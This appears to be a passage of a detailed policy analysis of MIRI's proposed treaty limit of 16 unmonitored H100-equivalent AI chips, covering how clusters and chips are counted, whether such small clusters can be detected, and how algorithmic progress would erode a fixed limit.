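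In the notes on If Anyone Builds It, the drafters say they picked 16 partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible. MIRI concedes elsewhere that even a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It also says that higher training thresholds would be more practical to monitor, since 100,000 chips on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a run of 10²⁴, but that it chose not to give this much weight. MIRI thus treats the difficulty of enforcement as a reason not to set the limit below 16, but not as a reason to raise it to a size that inspectors could reliably find. This makes sense for someone who thinks that a partly enforced low limit is safer than a well enforced high one, though a government that expected its rivals to cheat might well prefer the high limit.

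The number also happens to equal two standard H100 servers of eight chips each. Scher and colleagues give three such servers in one building as an example of a covered chip cluster. Their definition covers anything "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents, while the clause that lets small owners keep their chips describes holdings of "less than" 16. Neither covers somebody with exactly two servers, so negotiators would have to fix the wording.

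The remaining criterion is that 16 H100-equivalents should be too few to advance AI. Scher and colleagues say only that the limit is "plausibly sufficient" for this if research into better methods is also banned. They say that if the ban failed and methods kept improving at the past rate, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to give the same protection.

### The argument for 64 chips

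A reader who commented on the proposal online thought 16 was a bit too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match them, assuming 16-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. Because those runs hadn't caused a catastrophe, the reader thought the agreement should permit smaller ones. The reader proposed a limit of roughly 64 chips, so that a violator would need about 50 years to match the largest runs even with methods ten times as efficient.

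The arithmetic is correct. A tenfold improvement reduces the run from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 16-bit speed and 50 percent utilisation, 63 H100s would complete that run in 50 years, a figure the reader rounded up.

One of the draft's authors replied that the disagreement came largely from using different training thresholds, 10²⁴ FLOP and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The author added that 8-bit numbers were probably the better assumption because developers had begun to train with them. That change alone halves the reader's answer to 32 chips, which is twice MIRI's figure.

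The reply is right about the threshold, but it leaves out another large difference. The reader wanted a delay of 50 years and MIRI settled for two. These choices pull in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so the final numbers look much closer than the reasoning behind them. Combining each threshold with each delay, at 8-bit speed, makes this clear:

| Training run to prevent | Delay wanted | Limit in H100s |
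|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | 2 years (MIRI) | 16 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | 50 years (reader) | 0.6 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (reader) | 2 years (MIRI) | 800 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (reader) | 50 years (reader) | 32 |

Someone who accepted MIRI's view of what is dangerous and the reader's view of how long an agreement must hold would have to ban unmonitored ownership of a single H100. This is awkward for MIRI, which expects the halt might have to last decades. MIRI would presumably answer that the authorities are likely to find a secret cluster within two years. The argument would then depend on enforcement again.

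The tenfold allowance for better methods is the weakest part of the reader's case. The reader called it conservative, but another commenter pointed out that methods had improved by more than that over the previous 50 years. If methods improved threefold each year, they would exceed the allowance in just over two years, so it is conservative only if the research ban works very well.

The claim that frontier runs have been safe is stronger, since it rests on observation. MIRI objects that the frontier may be close to the danger. It notes that AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There was also anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development inside the companies. The claim that these runs have been safe has become harder to defend since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. And the same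 model may be more dangerous when someone has trained it in secret than when a company runs it under its own safeguards.

### How much of the number is evidence?

Anyone can check the speed and price of an H100 and the times in MIRI's calculation, given the assumptions about precision and utilisation. The figures for the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are estimates, but they would have to be too high by a factor of four or five for those models to fall below the threshold. Observation also supports MIRI's claim that models trained with 10²² FLOP have been harmless so far. Its claim that few hobbyists own 16 H100s is hard to doubt, given their price.

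MIRI's limit is as low as 16 chips because its training ban starts at one five-hundredth of the largest training run of its time, a margin that is almost entirely precaution. If negotiators had set the ban at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and kept the two-year delay, the same calculation would have given a limit of 8,000 chips, not far below the 10,000 or so that MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably find. The precaution therefore lowers the limit from a size that governments could very nearly detect to one that they probably can't. This loss of detectability may be worth accepting if MIRI is right about the danger, but it results from the precaution and deserves as much argument as the threshold itself.

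The two-year delay is also a judgement, with less justification than the training threshold. MIRI devotes a whole essay to the thresholds and only a sentence or two to the delay, even though halving the delay changes the chip limit as much as doubling the threshold.

MIRI doesn't claim that 16 will always be the right limit. A footnote to Article II of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website says that 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, and calls it "likely still safe for some time yet". Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to eight, and they have the coalition's technical body review it. If testing showed that models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP were becoming more capable than expected, the head of that body could immediately lower the limit for 30 days. Keeping it lower would require a majority vote in a council of 15 countries under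 the treaty on the book's website. The November version leaves the decision to a council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which could refuse.

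## What counts as one holding, and how are different chips converted?

Changing the rule for which chips to add together could matter more than lowering MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to eight. A university with ten H100s in its physics department and ten in a medical school across town might have nothing to declare under MIRI's draft, which counts the chips in each cluster rather than the owner's total. If the university replaced them with the same number of newer chips, each department could exceed the limit by itself.

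### Same place, fast connection or joint work

In Article II of their draft, Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines that house them exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second (Gbit/s), or if someone has networked them to work on tasks together.

Location is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can count the chips in a room without knowing how they are connected. But the draft doesn't define "the same place". Its example of three H100 servers "residing in the same building" suggests the building is the boundary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of large clusters, uses a wider boundary, counting everything on a continuous campus as one cluster. If the medical school were next door to the physics department, the building rule would give two exempt clusters of ten, while the campus rule would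 give one covered cluster of 20.

The location test also applies regardless of who owns the chips. Two unrelated start-ups that each keep two H100 servers in the same building would have 32 chips between them. Article V makes the government responsible for getting those chips into a declared facility, but doesn't specify what each company has to do. Chips may also count when they aren't plugged in, so a shop with 38 high-end graphics cards in its stockroom could have a covered cluster. Broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the coalition's technical body certifies that they have been destroyed.

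Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not exceed it. They add up the bandwidth between all the separate machines, so a large network could exceed 25 Gbit/s even if each connection were slow. Machines in the same building count together anyway, so this test matters mainly for chips in different buildings.

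An earlier reporting rule, which US officials proposed under Executive Order 14110, would have covered clusters above its computing-speed threshold only if their connections were also faster than 300 Gbit/s (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Under MIRI's draft, chips with slower connections would still count together if they shared a building or a task.

The joint-work test sets no minimum connection speed, so it can cover chips in different cities. It could also cover people whom nobody is worried about, such as volunteers who lend their home graphics cards to a scientific simulation. They are using networked chips to do a task together, and the wording isn't limited to AI tasks.

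This test is also the hardest to apply. Deciding whether two small sets of chips are exempt requires knowing whether they are working together, but the exemption exists so that nobody has to check what small sets are doing.

### A limit per cluster or a limit per owner

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead suggest making it illegal for individuals to "own" more than eight or so unmonitored H100s. Under a limit per owner, the university's 20 chips would count together wherever it kept them. Yudkowsky and Soares were answering a reader's objection rather than drafting a law, so they may not have meant to choose between the two rules. They also mention only individuals, but a real agreement would have to cover companies and universities too.

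A per-cluster limit doesn't restrict how many chips one person can own in total. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by prohibiting owners of exempt chips from combining them into a larger cluster, rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for prohibited training. It also prohibits governments from breaking up clusters to avoid having to declare them. These clauses would make it easier to punish someone who was caught, but they don't cap total ownership.

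A limit per owner caps each owner's total but lets several owners pool their chips. Negotiators would also have to define an owner by deciding whether a parent company and its subsidiaries count as one, whether university departments count separately, and whether a leased chip belongs to the company that uses it or the one that leases it out. Inspectors can check a limit per location by visiting a building, but to check a limit per owner they need records that link chips in different buildings to the same owner.

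An agreement could use both rules and require monitoring for anyone who exceeded either. That would close most of the gap in each rule, but governments would need ownership records for very small numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues considered and rejected registering every chip and sale above one H100-equivalent. They expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters, and think whistleblower protections would help reveal any new clusters. That seems plausible for chips in large data centres, but the catalogue would omit holdings that were always below the limit.

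Article VI of the draft would have inspectors track newly made AI chips until someone installs them in declared clusters. Read literally, this would prevent new chips from reaching small, unmonitored owners, so the exemption would apply only to chips that people already had when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this, because the same article presumes approval for chip sales within and between member countries. For a small laboratory that needs to replace its chips, whether the exemption covers new ones could matter more than whether the limit is eight or 16.

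### How the draft converts one chip into another

MIRI's draft measures a chip's speed by its Total Processing Performance (TPP), using this formula:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula multiplies by two because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number it multiplies.

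The draft's original text rounds the H100's speed up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion steps. This gives each chip a TPP of 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit of 16 H100s equals a total TPP of 253,440.

American officials already use TPP to decide which chips need an export licence. The H100's TPP is almost ten times their threshold, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the American think tank IFP. The regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require exporters applying for a licence to add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment. MIRI's calculation would therefore be familiar to customs authorities and chip companies.

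Scher and colleagues call the total "aggregate effective computing capacity", but they calculate it by adding up nominal speeds. They make no deduction for chips that work badly together, so 16 H100s with slow connections count the same as 16 in a well-designed cluster.

The table applies this method to several chips. The speeds of the datacentre chips other than the B300 come from Rahman. The speeds of the B300 and the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, come from NVIDIA.

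| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100-equivalents | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 50 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 990 | 1.00 | 16 |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 990 | 1.00 | 16 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (GB200) | 2,250 | 2.27 | 7 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (B300) | about 2,250 | about 2.27 | 7 |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 0.46 | 34 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 0.93 | 17 |
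| Huawei Ascend 910C | 600 | 0.61 | 26 |
| NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 | 419 | 0.42 | 37 |

Scher and colleagues would count any advanced chip that someone could configure to train or run AI, and they don't try to separate AI chips sharply from other advanced ones. The owner of two eight-chip H100 servers is exactly at the limit and would exceed it by putting one gaming computer in the same building.

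Seven Blackwell chips equal 15.9 H100-equivalents, just within the limit, but manufacturers usually sell them in servers of eight, which equal 18.2. A laboratory that replaced an eight-chip H100 server with an eight-chip Blackwell server would go from half the limit to above it. NVIDIA also sells a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the GB200 NVL72, which equals about 164 H100s, or about ten times the limit.

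*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of these chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, by about 2028 one new chip would be 16 times as fast as the H100, which was released in 2022. That chip could use up the whole limit unless the agreement also slowed chip design. Aguirre's concern that a fixed limit on speed would eventually cover single chips could therefore become relevant quite soon.

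### Why the number format changes the count

Chips can calculate with shorter numbers, which saves time and memory but reduces precision. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so it scores 15,840 at both lengths.

TPP is therefore a useful correction to advertised speeds. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, which makes it look faster than three H100s. That figure uses 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. MIRI's formula excludes sparsity, which reduces the speed to 1,676 trillion. Multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 6,704, or 0.42 H100-equivalents.

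The correction works less well if a chip's speed doesn't double each time the numbers get half as long. Doubling would make the B300 four times as fast at 4-bit operations as at 16-bit ones, but it is about six times as fast. It therefore counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents based on its 16-bit speed and 3.4 based on its 4-bit speed, so five B300s count as either 11.4 or 17. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent both by its 16-bit speed and by its TPP, and don't explain which to use when they disagree. The owner of those five chips wouldn't know whether to declare them.

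Del Sozzo and colleagues argue against mixing formats when measuring progress. "Huang's law", a popular account of NVIDIA's progress, compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at four. They calculate that this makes progress look nearly twice as fast as it was, and shorter formats can do less. Their argument supports counting every chip at 16 bits. But if developers learn to train good models with 4-bit numbers, that count will understate what the newest chips can do. IFP faced the same uncertainty when it estimated America's lead over China in computing power if exports of NVIDIA's H200 were unrestricted. The lead would shrink to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopted 4-bit numbers.

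MIRI's training threshold, unlike its limit on holdings, counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. If 4-bit operations run four times as fast as 16-bit ones, seven Blackwell chips at 50 percent utilisation would perform about 3.15 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second and reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year. Sixteen H100s, which have almost the same TPP, would need two years because 8-bit is the shortest format that gives them a proportional speedup.

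A 4-bit run might produce a worse model, so 4-bit training does not necessarily halve the time needed to build something dangerous. But the two-year delay in MIRI's calculation applies to the H100 and may not hold for another chip with the same score. Negotiators who care mainly about the delay could base the limit on the fastest format developers can train in, and revise it when that format changes.

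### Adding a memory limit

NVIDIA's H200 has the same main processor and speed as the H100, but more high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. It counts as one H100-equivalent under MIRI's original rule, although its extra memory lets it hold a larger model.

In May 2026, Rahman, who works at MIRI, proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeded either limit would need monitoring. He reasons that chips with a lot of memory for their speed can hold larger models while staying under a limit based on speed alone. Neither limit caps the total someone could hold across many clusters. Rahman presents the memory limit as a supplement to other measures.

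The two limits permit very different numbers of some chips:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Most chips under the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| GH200 | 144 GB | 16 | 8 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 192 GB | 7 | 6 |
| TPU v6e | 32 GB | 17 | 40 |

The H100 and TPU v6e are unaffected, since the existing speed limit is at least as strict for them. The number of unmonitored Blackwell chips falls from seven to six, and the number of GH200s falls by half. The largest change is for the A100, an older chip that is slow for the amount of memory it has.

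Rahman calls the added burden minimal in his text and rates it low in a comparison of possible measures. He says that ordinary research workstations with four to eight chips would stay below the limit, as would NVIDIA's eight-chip servers with 640 GB. Computer farms that render images would too, because they use GDDR, a cheaper graphics memory that the proposal doesn't count. Gaming cards also use GDDR, so only the speed limit would restrict them.

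These examples support his claim for H100 servers and most workstations, but they leave out owners of 17 to 50 A100s. A laboratory with three eight-chip A100 servers has the computing speed of about 7.6 H100s, less than half the speed limit. But it has 1,920 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so the proposal would still require it to register. Rahman doesn't estimate how many such laboratories there are, and without that number it is hard to call the burden minimal.

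He also gives two different thresholds for registration. He recommends 1,280 GB, but then writes that only clusters with "4,000 GB of HBM or more", which usually means 17 or more chips, would have to register. Seventeen H100s have 1,360 GB, so the chip count fits the lower figure. The higher figure may be a slip, since 4,000 GB is the memory of 50 A100s, an example he uses earlier in the same passage.

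With a limit of 4,000 GB, the burden would clearly be minimal, as Rahman claims, and the laboratory with 24 A100s would have nothing to register. But the rule would also have almost no effect, because it would only reduce the permitted number of A100s from 50 to 49 and would change nothing for the other four chips in the table. Rahman needs to show that the burden would also be minimal at 1,280 GB.

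Scher and colleagues originally left memory out because they thought it mattered less than speed. Their revised draft covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory, which sets the memory limit at 1,280 GB. It also puts the H100's speed at 989 trillion operations per second, which lowers the speed limit slightly, to 253,184 TPP.

The memory limit may matter most for chips that already exist. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory on NVIDIA's datacentre chips doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as their 16-bit speed grew. If that continues, new chips will reach the speed limit before the memory limit. Blackwell has 2.4 times the H100's memory and 2.27 times its speed, so it hasn't followed the pattern so far.

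## Can a limit of a few dozen chips be enforced?

Rules for counting chips, including a memory limit, help only once inspectors know the chips exist. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers and draw about 16 kilowatts (kW) of power. Open research shows that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw as little as about 10 megawatts (MW), but that is still roughly 600 times as much. Every proposed limit on unmonitored holdings, from eight chips to about 100, is far below that size.

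Enforcing such a limit would therefore depend more on records and informants than on satellites. A government also has many more ways to find 16 chips in its own country than in a rival's.

### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Scher and colleagues rank data centres from easy to find at 100,000 chips to quite difficult below 100. This ranking is their judgement and isn't based on tests. The largest sites are easy to find because they need substations and transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images.

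In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out where enforcement would fail. They examined whether each of the three tasks of enforcement would still be feasible as the permitted quantity of chips fell.

They expect two of the tasks to remain feasible. Inspectors can watch each declared chip individually and, as a last resort, cut the power to the building, so a lower limit makes this work more expensive but still possible. Tracking new chips is also manageable because few companies make them. Three firms produce high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Authorities could follow each chip from the factory, whatever the size of the cluster it ends up in.

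The remaining task is to find existing chips that nobody has declared. Searchers have to look for signs of a data centre, and the most useful sign is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller that a hospital or supermarket uses. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

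| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Known data centres at or above this power | MIRI's view of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | No direct estimate | Unclear |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | Quite difficult below this size |
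| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | No estimate | Challenging |

Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres use power steadily day and night, which helps distinguish them from offices but not from cold stores or telephone exchanges. A steady load of 100 kW would not stand out among the millions of commercial customers in the United States.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

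The four misses suggest that the program fails somewhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, but four is a small sample, and with no site in that range to test, the true limit could be nearer 4,000 chips than 10,000. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which determine how many ordinary buildings inspectors would have to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open-research analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. But they also assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a government were hiding it, they could not rule out an undiscovered cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

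Public records miss sites much larger than those satellites miss. Epoch AI maps data centres from permits, company documents and images. It warns that many sites below 100 MW could escape its searches and together hold a significant amount of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes a common argument for controlling chips, that they are easier to detect than data or algorithms. That argument is about large-scale AI development and gives little support to a limit of 16 chips.

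The gap is also likely to widen, because satellites detect a building's power and cooling rather than its computing speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of one large data centre, lists an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for the site's computers as of its September 2026 update, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW each. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than 1,400 times MIRI's limit.

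### Looking for the chips instead of the building

MIRI doesn't expect satellites to find a cluster of 16 chips. In an appendix that rates search methods by cluster size, Scher and colleagues give satellites no role in finding clusters of 100 chips or fewer. They rely instead on the fact that somebody made, sold, bought and installed every chip.

Owners would have to report any cluster above the limit. Authorities would compare those reports with several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors, then visit buyers whose chips did not appear in the reports. Governments could also buy chips from small owners or offer them cheap electricity in a monitored facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes using records from suppliers of other data-centre equipment, though a couple of servers would need little of that equipment.

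Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

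That is a good result for researchers without the power to demand documents, and a government could do better. But a million chips would make 62,500 sets of 16. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had traced just 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large facilities.

Records are worst for the chips that the United States and China would most want to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply-chain records that authorities would use to trace other chips. He also warns that governments might keep chips at military sites and refuse to let foreign inspectors count them.

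New chips are a more promising target. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, considers them much easier to track than chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if authorities tracked all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Any chips they missed would eventually wear out or become obsolete, which Scher and colleagues say typically happens within a few years. This is probably the best reason to think a low limit could eventually be enforced, but 16 chips would need to last only two years to reach the threshold for MIRI's training ban.

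### Monitoring sales above one H100

Small buyers could still build a new cluster from chips bought separately. In its notes, MIRI therefore asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and detect new clusters above the limit.

The duty would apply well below the limit on holdings. One Blackwell chip, at 2.27 H100-equivalents, would trigger it. Three GeForce RTX 5090 gaming cards, at about 1.3 in total, would also trigger it, but two would not. The buyer could still own and use the chips without oversight. The purpose is to let authorities notice when purchases start to add up to a cluster.

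The phrase "reasonable effort" is vague. Scher and colleagues don't say whether shops must report sales, how long anyone must keep the records, or whether resales count. Because they decided against a register, a government could meet its duty without knowing who owned 20 chips.

Whistleblowers are the other main source. MIRI's draft would protect them from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. This could work well against a secret government project, which needs many staff, but it would work less well against 16 chips, because very few people may know about them. MIRI's appendix rates whistleblowers as only somewhat useful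 to domestic authorities.

Scher describes clusters of fewer than eight H100-equivalents as "effectively undetectable" and knows of no mechanism that could reliably find them all, though he didn't study the question in detail. MIRI's fallback limit of eight would require governments to find clusters only slightly larger than these.

### A staged introduction

In the notes to its draft, MIRI suggests an alternative in which governments start with the largest clusters instead of looking for every cluster at once. Countries would declare and centralise all data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, then those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and then progressively smaller ones. The limit would fall as intelligence services improved their searches.

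Monitoring the largest data centres first would quickly cover most of the world's AI computing power, because a small number of them contain most of it. MIRI's notes on *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledge that introducing the limit more slowly gives governments more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

The appendix to the November 2025 draft has a more ambitious timetable. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would take two years to register all those above 16.

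The two-year period is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in Article V. The appendix expects owners to have reported their clusters by day 100, so the rest of the two years would presumably be for finding unreported clusters. But a country still searching after 120 days would already be in breach of Article V.

The timetable also weakens MIRI's justification for the limit of 16 chips, which is that 16 chips would need two years to reach the training ban's compute threshold. Authorities may take just as long to find clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. In that time, a hidden cluster of almost 100 could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than was used to train gpt-oss-120B. The two-year delay would therefore protect the ban only if authorities found the larger clusters much earlier than the timetable requires.

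### Should an agreement set a limit that it cannot detect?

A limit that nobody can check may do more harm than good. Honest laboratories would bear the burden of complying, while rival governments would go on suspecting each other. On this view, negotiators should find out what inspectors can detect and set the limit there. In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten say that a pause seems enforceable as long as the training runs it must prevent need more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They don't propose a limit based on what inspectors can detect.

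MIRI cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests, as its precedent for this approach. Eleven years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons. MIRI's staged option would work the same way, starting with what countries can verify and adding another restriction later.

But governments could tolerate underground nuclear tests while they waited for something better. MIRI considers creating even one superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so it can't accept a gap as large as the one a 10,000-chip limit would leave. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could reach the threshold for MIRI's training ban in just over a day. Over two years they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the largest training runs of late 2025.

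A detectable limit would fit *A Narrow Path* better than it would fit MIRI's proposal. Ten thousand H100s would take just over three years to reach the plan's threshold for banned training. Its ceiling of about 10,100 H100s is almost exactly the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable. Its licensing threshold of about 101 H100s has the same detection problem as MIRI's limit.

The argument for a low limit is that it makes any larger undeclared cluster a clear breach. Suppose inspectors find 500 undeclared H100s. If the legal limit were 10,000, the owner would have broken no rule on holdings, and the inspectors would have to show what the chips had been computing. Five hundred chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, so the investigation might come too late. If the limit were 16, the inspectors could establish a breach just by counting the chips.

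A low limit could also deter people even if the authorities were unlikely to find a cluster in any given month. If they had a 30 percent chance each year of finding a cluster of 16 chips (an invented figure), they would have a 51 percent chance of finding it within the two years it needs to reach the banned amount of training. A cluster of eight chips would need four years, so the chance of finding it would rise to 76 percent if the yearly chance stayed the same. Lowering the limit can therefore make a violator more likely to be caught, provided that smaller clusters aren't too much harder to find. Nobody has published an estimate of the yearly chance, so MIRI can't yet show that two years is long enough.

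The argument from clear breaches has two weaknesses. First, a breach is clear only if the counting rules are clear, and under MIRI's original rule, five NVIDIA B300 chips could be either above or below the limit. Second, a low limit would turn careless owners into violators. If inspectors kept finding forgotten servers in university basements, an undeclared cluster would no longer be strong evidence of a deliberate violation. Barnett also warns that lowering the limit makes tracking harder and more intrusive.

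Even so, a low limit seems defensible as domestic law. Governments enforce many rules without being able to detect every violation. Most companies and universities would probably declare their chips once the law required it, which would leave fewer places to search for undeclared ones.

The limit is much less useful as a promise between rivals. Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting as very useful for international verification even at 16 chips, but rivals would receive the reports through the government they suspect. MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 a year, so inspectors could confirm a suspicion but could not search thousands of buildings. Each inspection would also need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory.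 The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse challenge inspections, but Scher notes that nobody has ever used one.

Rival governments may not need to find every set of 16 chips. A government that cheated would have little reason to spend two years breaking the training ban with 16 chips when 1,000 H100s could do it in 12 days. Clusters of roughly 100 to 10,000 chips are more worrying because they are large enough to break the ban within four months and small enough that satellites may miss them. Better evidence about clusters in that range would do more to help rivals trust the agreement than choosing between a limit of eight chips and one of 16.

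## How fast would algorithmic progress make a fixed limit too high?

Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount of training computation above which MIRI proposes a ban. Even if inspectors found every larger cluster, the time those chips need to train an equally capable model would shrink, because developers keep finding ways to do it with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it, perhaps most, comes from better training data. Estimates of its speed range from no improvement to sixtyfold a year.

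### How the limit erodes

Suppose the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of g each year. A violator who starts a year later then needs only 1/g as long to produce the same model. To preserve the original delay, the agreement would have to divide the permitted number of chips by g every year:

**N(t) = N(0) / gᵗ**

N(0) is the limit when the agreement begins and N(t) is the limit t years later. If g is three, a limit that starts at 16 chips falls to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three.

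| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Limit reaches 8 H100s | Limit reaches 1 H100 | Limit reaches one RTX 5090 gaming card (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 6.8 years | 9.0 years |
| Threefold | 0.6 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Sixfold | 0.4 years | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |

The lowest rate is a guess at how fast methods might improve if governments restricted research. No such restriction exists, so nobody has measured this rate. Threefold is the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, and sixfold is a more recent central estimate.

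If the limit stayed at 16 chips, a violator would need less time each year to train the same model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that took two years to train at the start would take 27 days after three years. It would take seven months if the annual gain were 1.5-fold, and less than four days if it were sixfold.

These rates make the choice of starting number look less important. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that progress would make up the difference between eight chips and 16 in less than eight months, and the difference between 16 chips and the 101 in *A Narrow Path* in about 20 months. An error in the estimated rate would soon matter more than either difference.

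Algorithmic progress would also make the training thresholds too high. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after 4.2 years 10²² FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ FLOP achieved when the agreement began. Anybody could then train such a model without approval, and 16 H100s could do it in about a week. If the agreement lowered only its chip limit, its rules on declared training would therefore let people train increasingly capable models without approval.

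### How fast have methods improved?

Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of models from 2012 to 2023. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate how much of AI's improvement came from growth in training computation and attribute the rest to better methods.

That division is hard to make because developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the 2024 study's total at 22,000-fold over 11 years. They also cite an argument that correcting for this overlap could reduce the total about tenfold. That would lower the average annual rate only from about 2.5-fold to about twofold.

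The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. Newer work tends to find faster progress.

Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Llama models. Models within each family shared the same training methods and data, so any difference in capability between them should have come from the amount of training.

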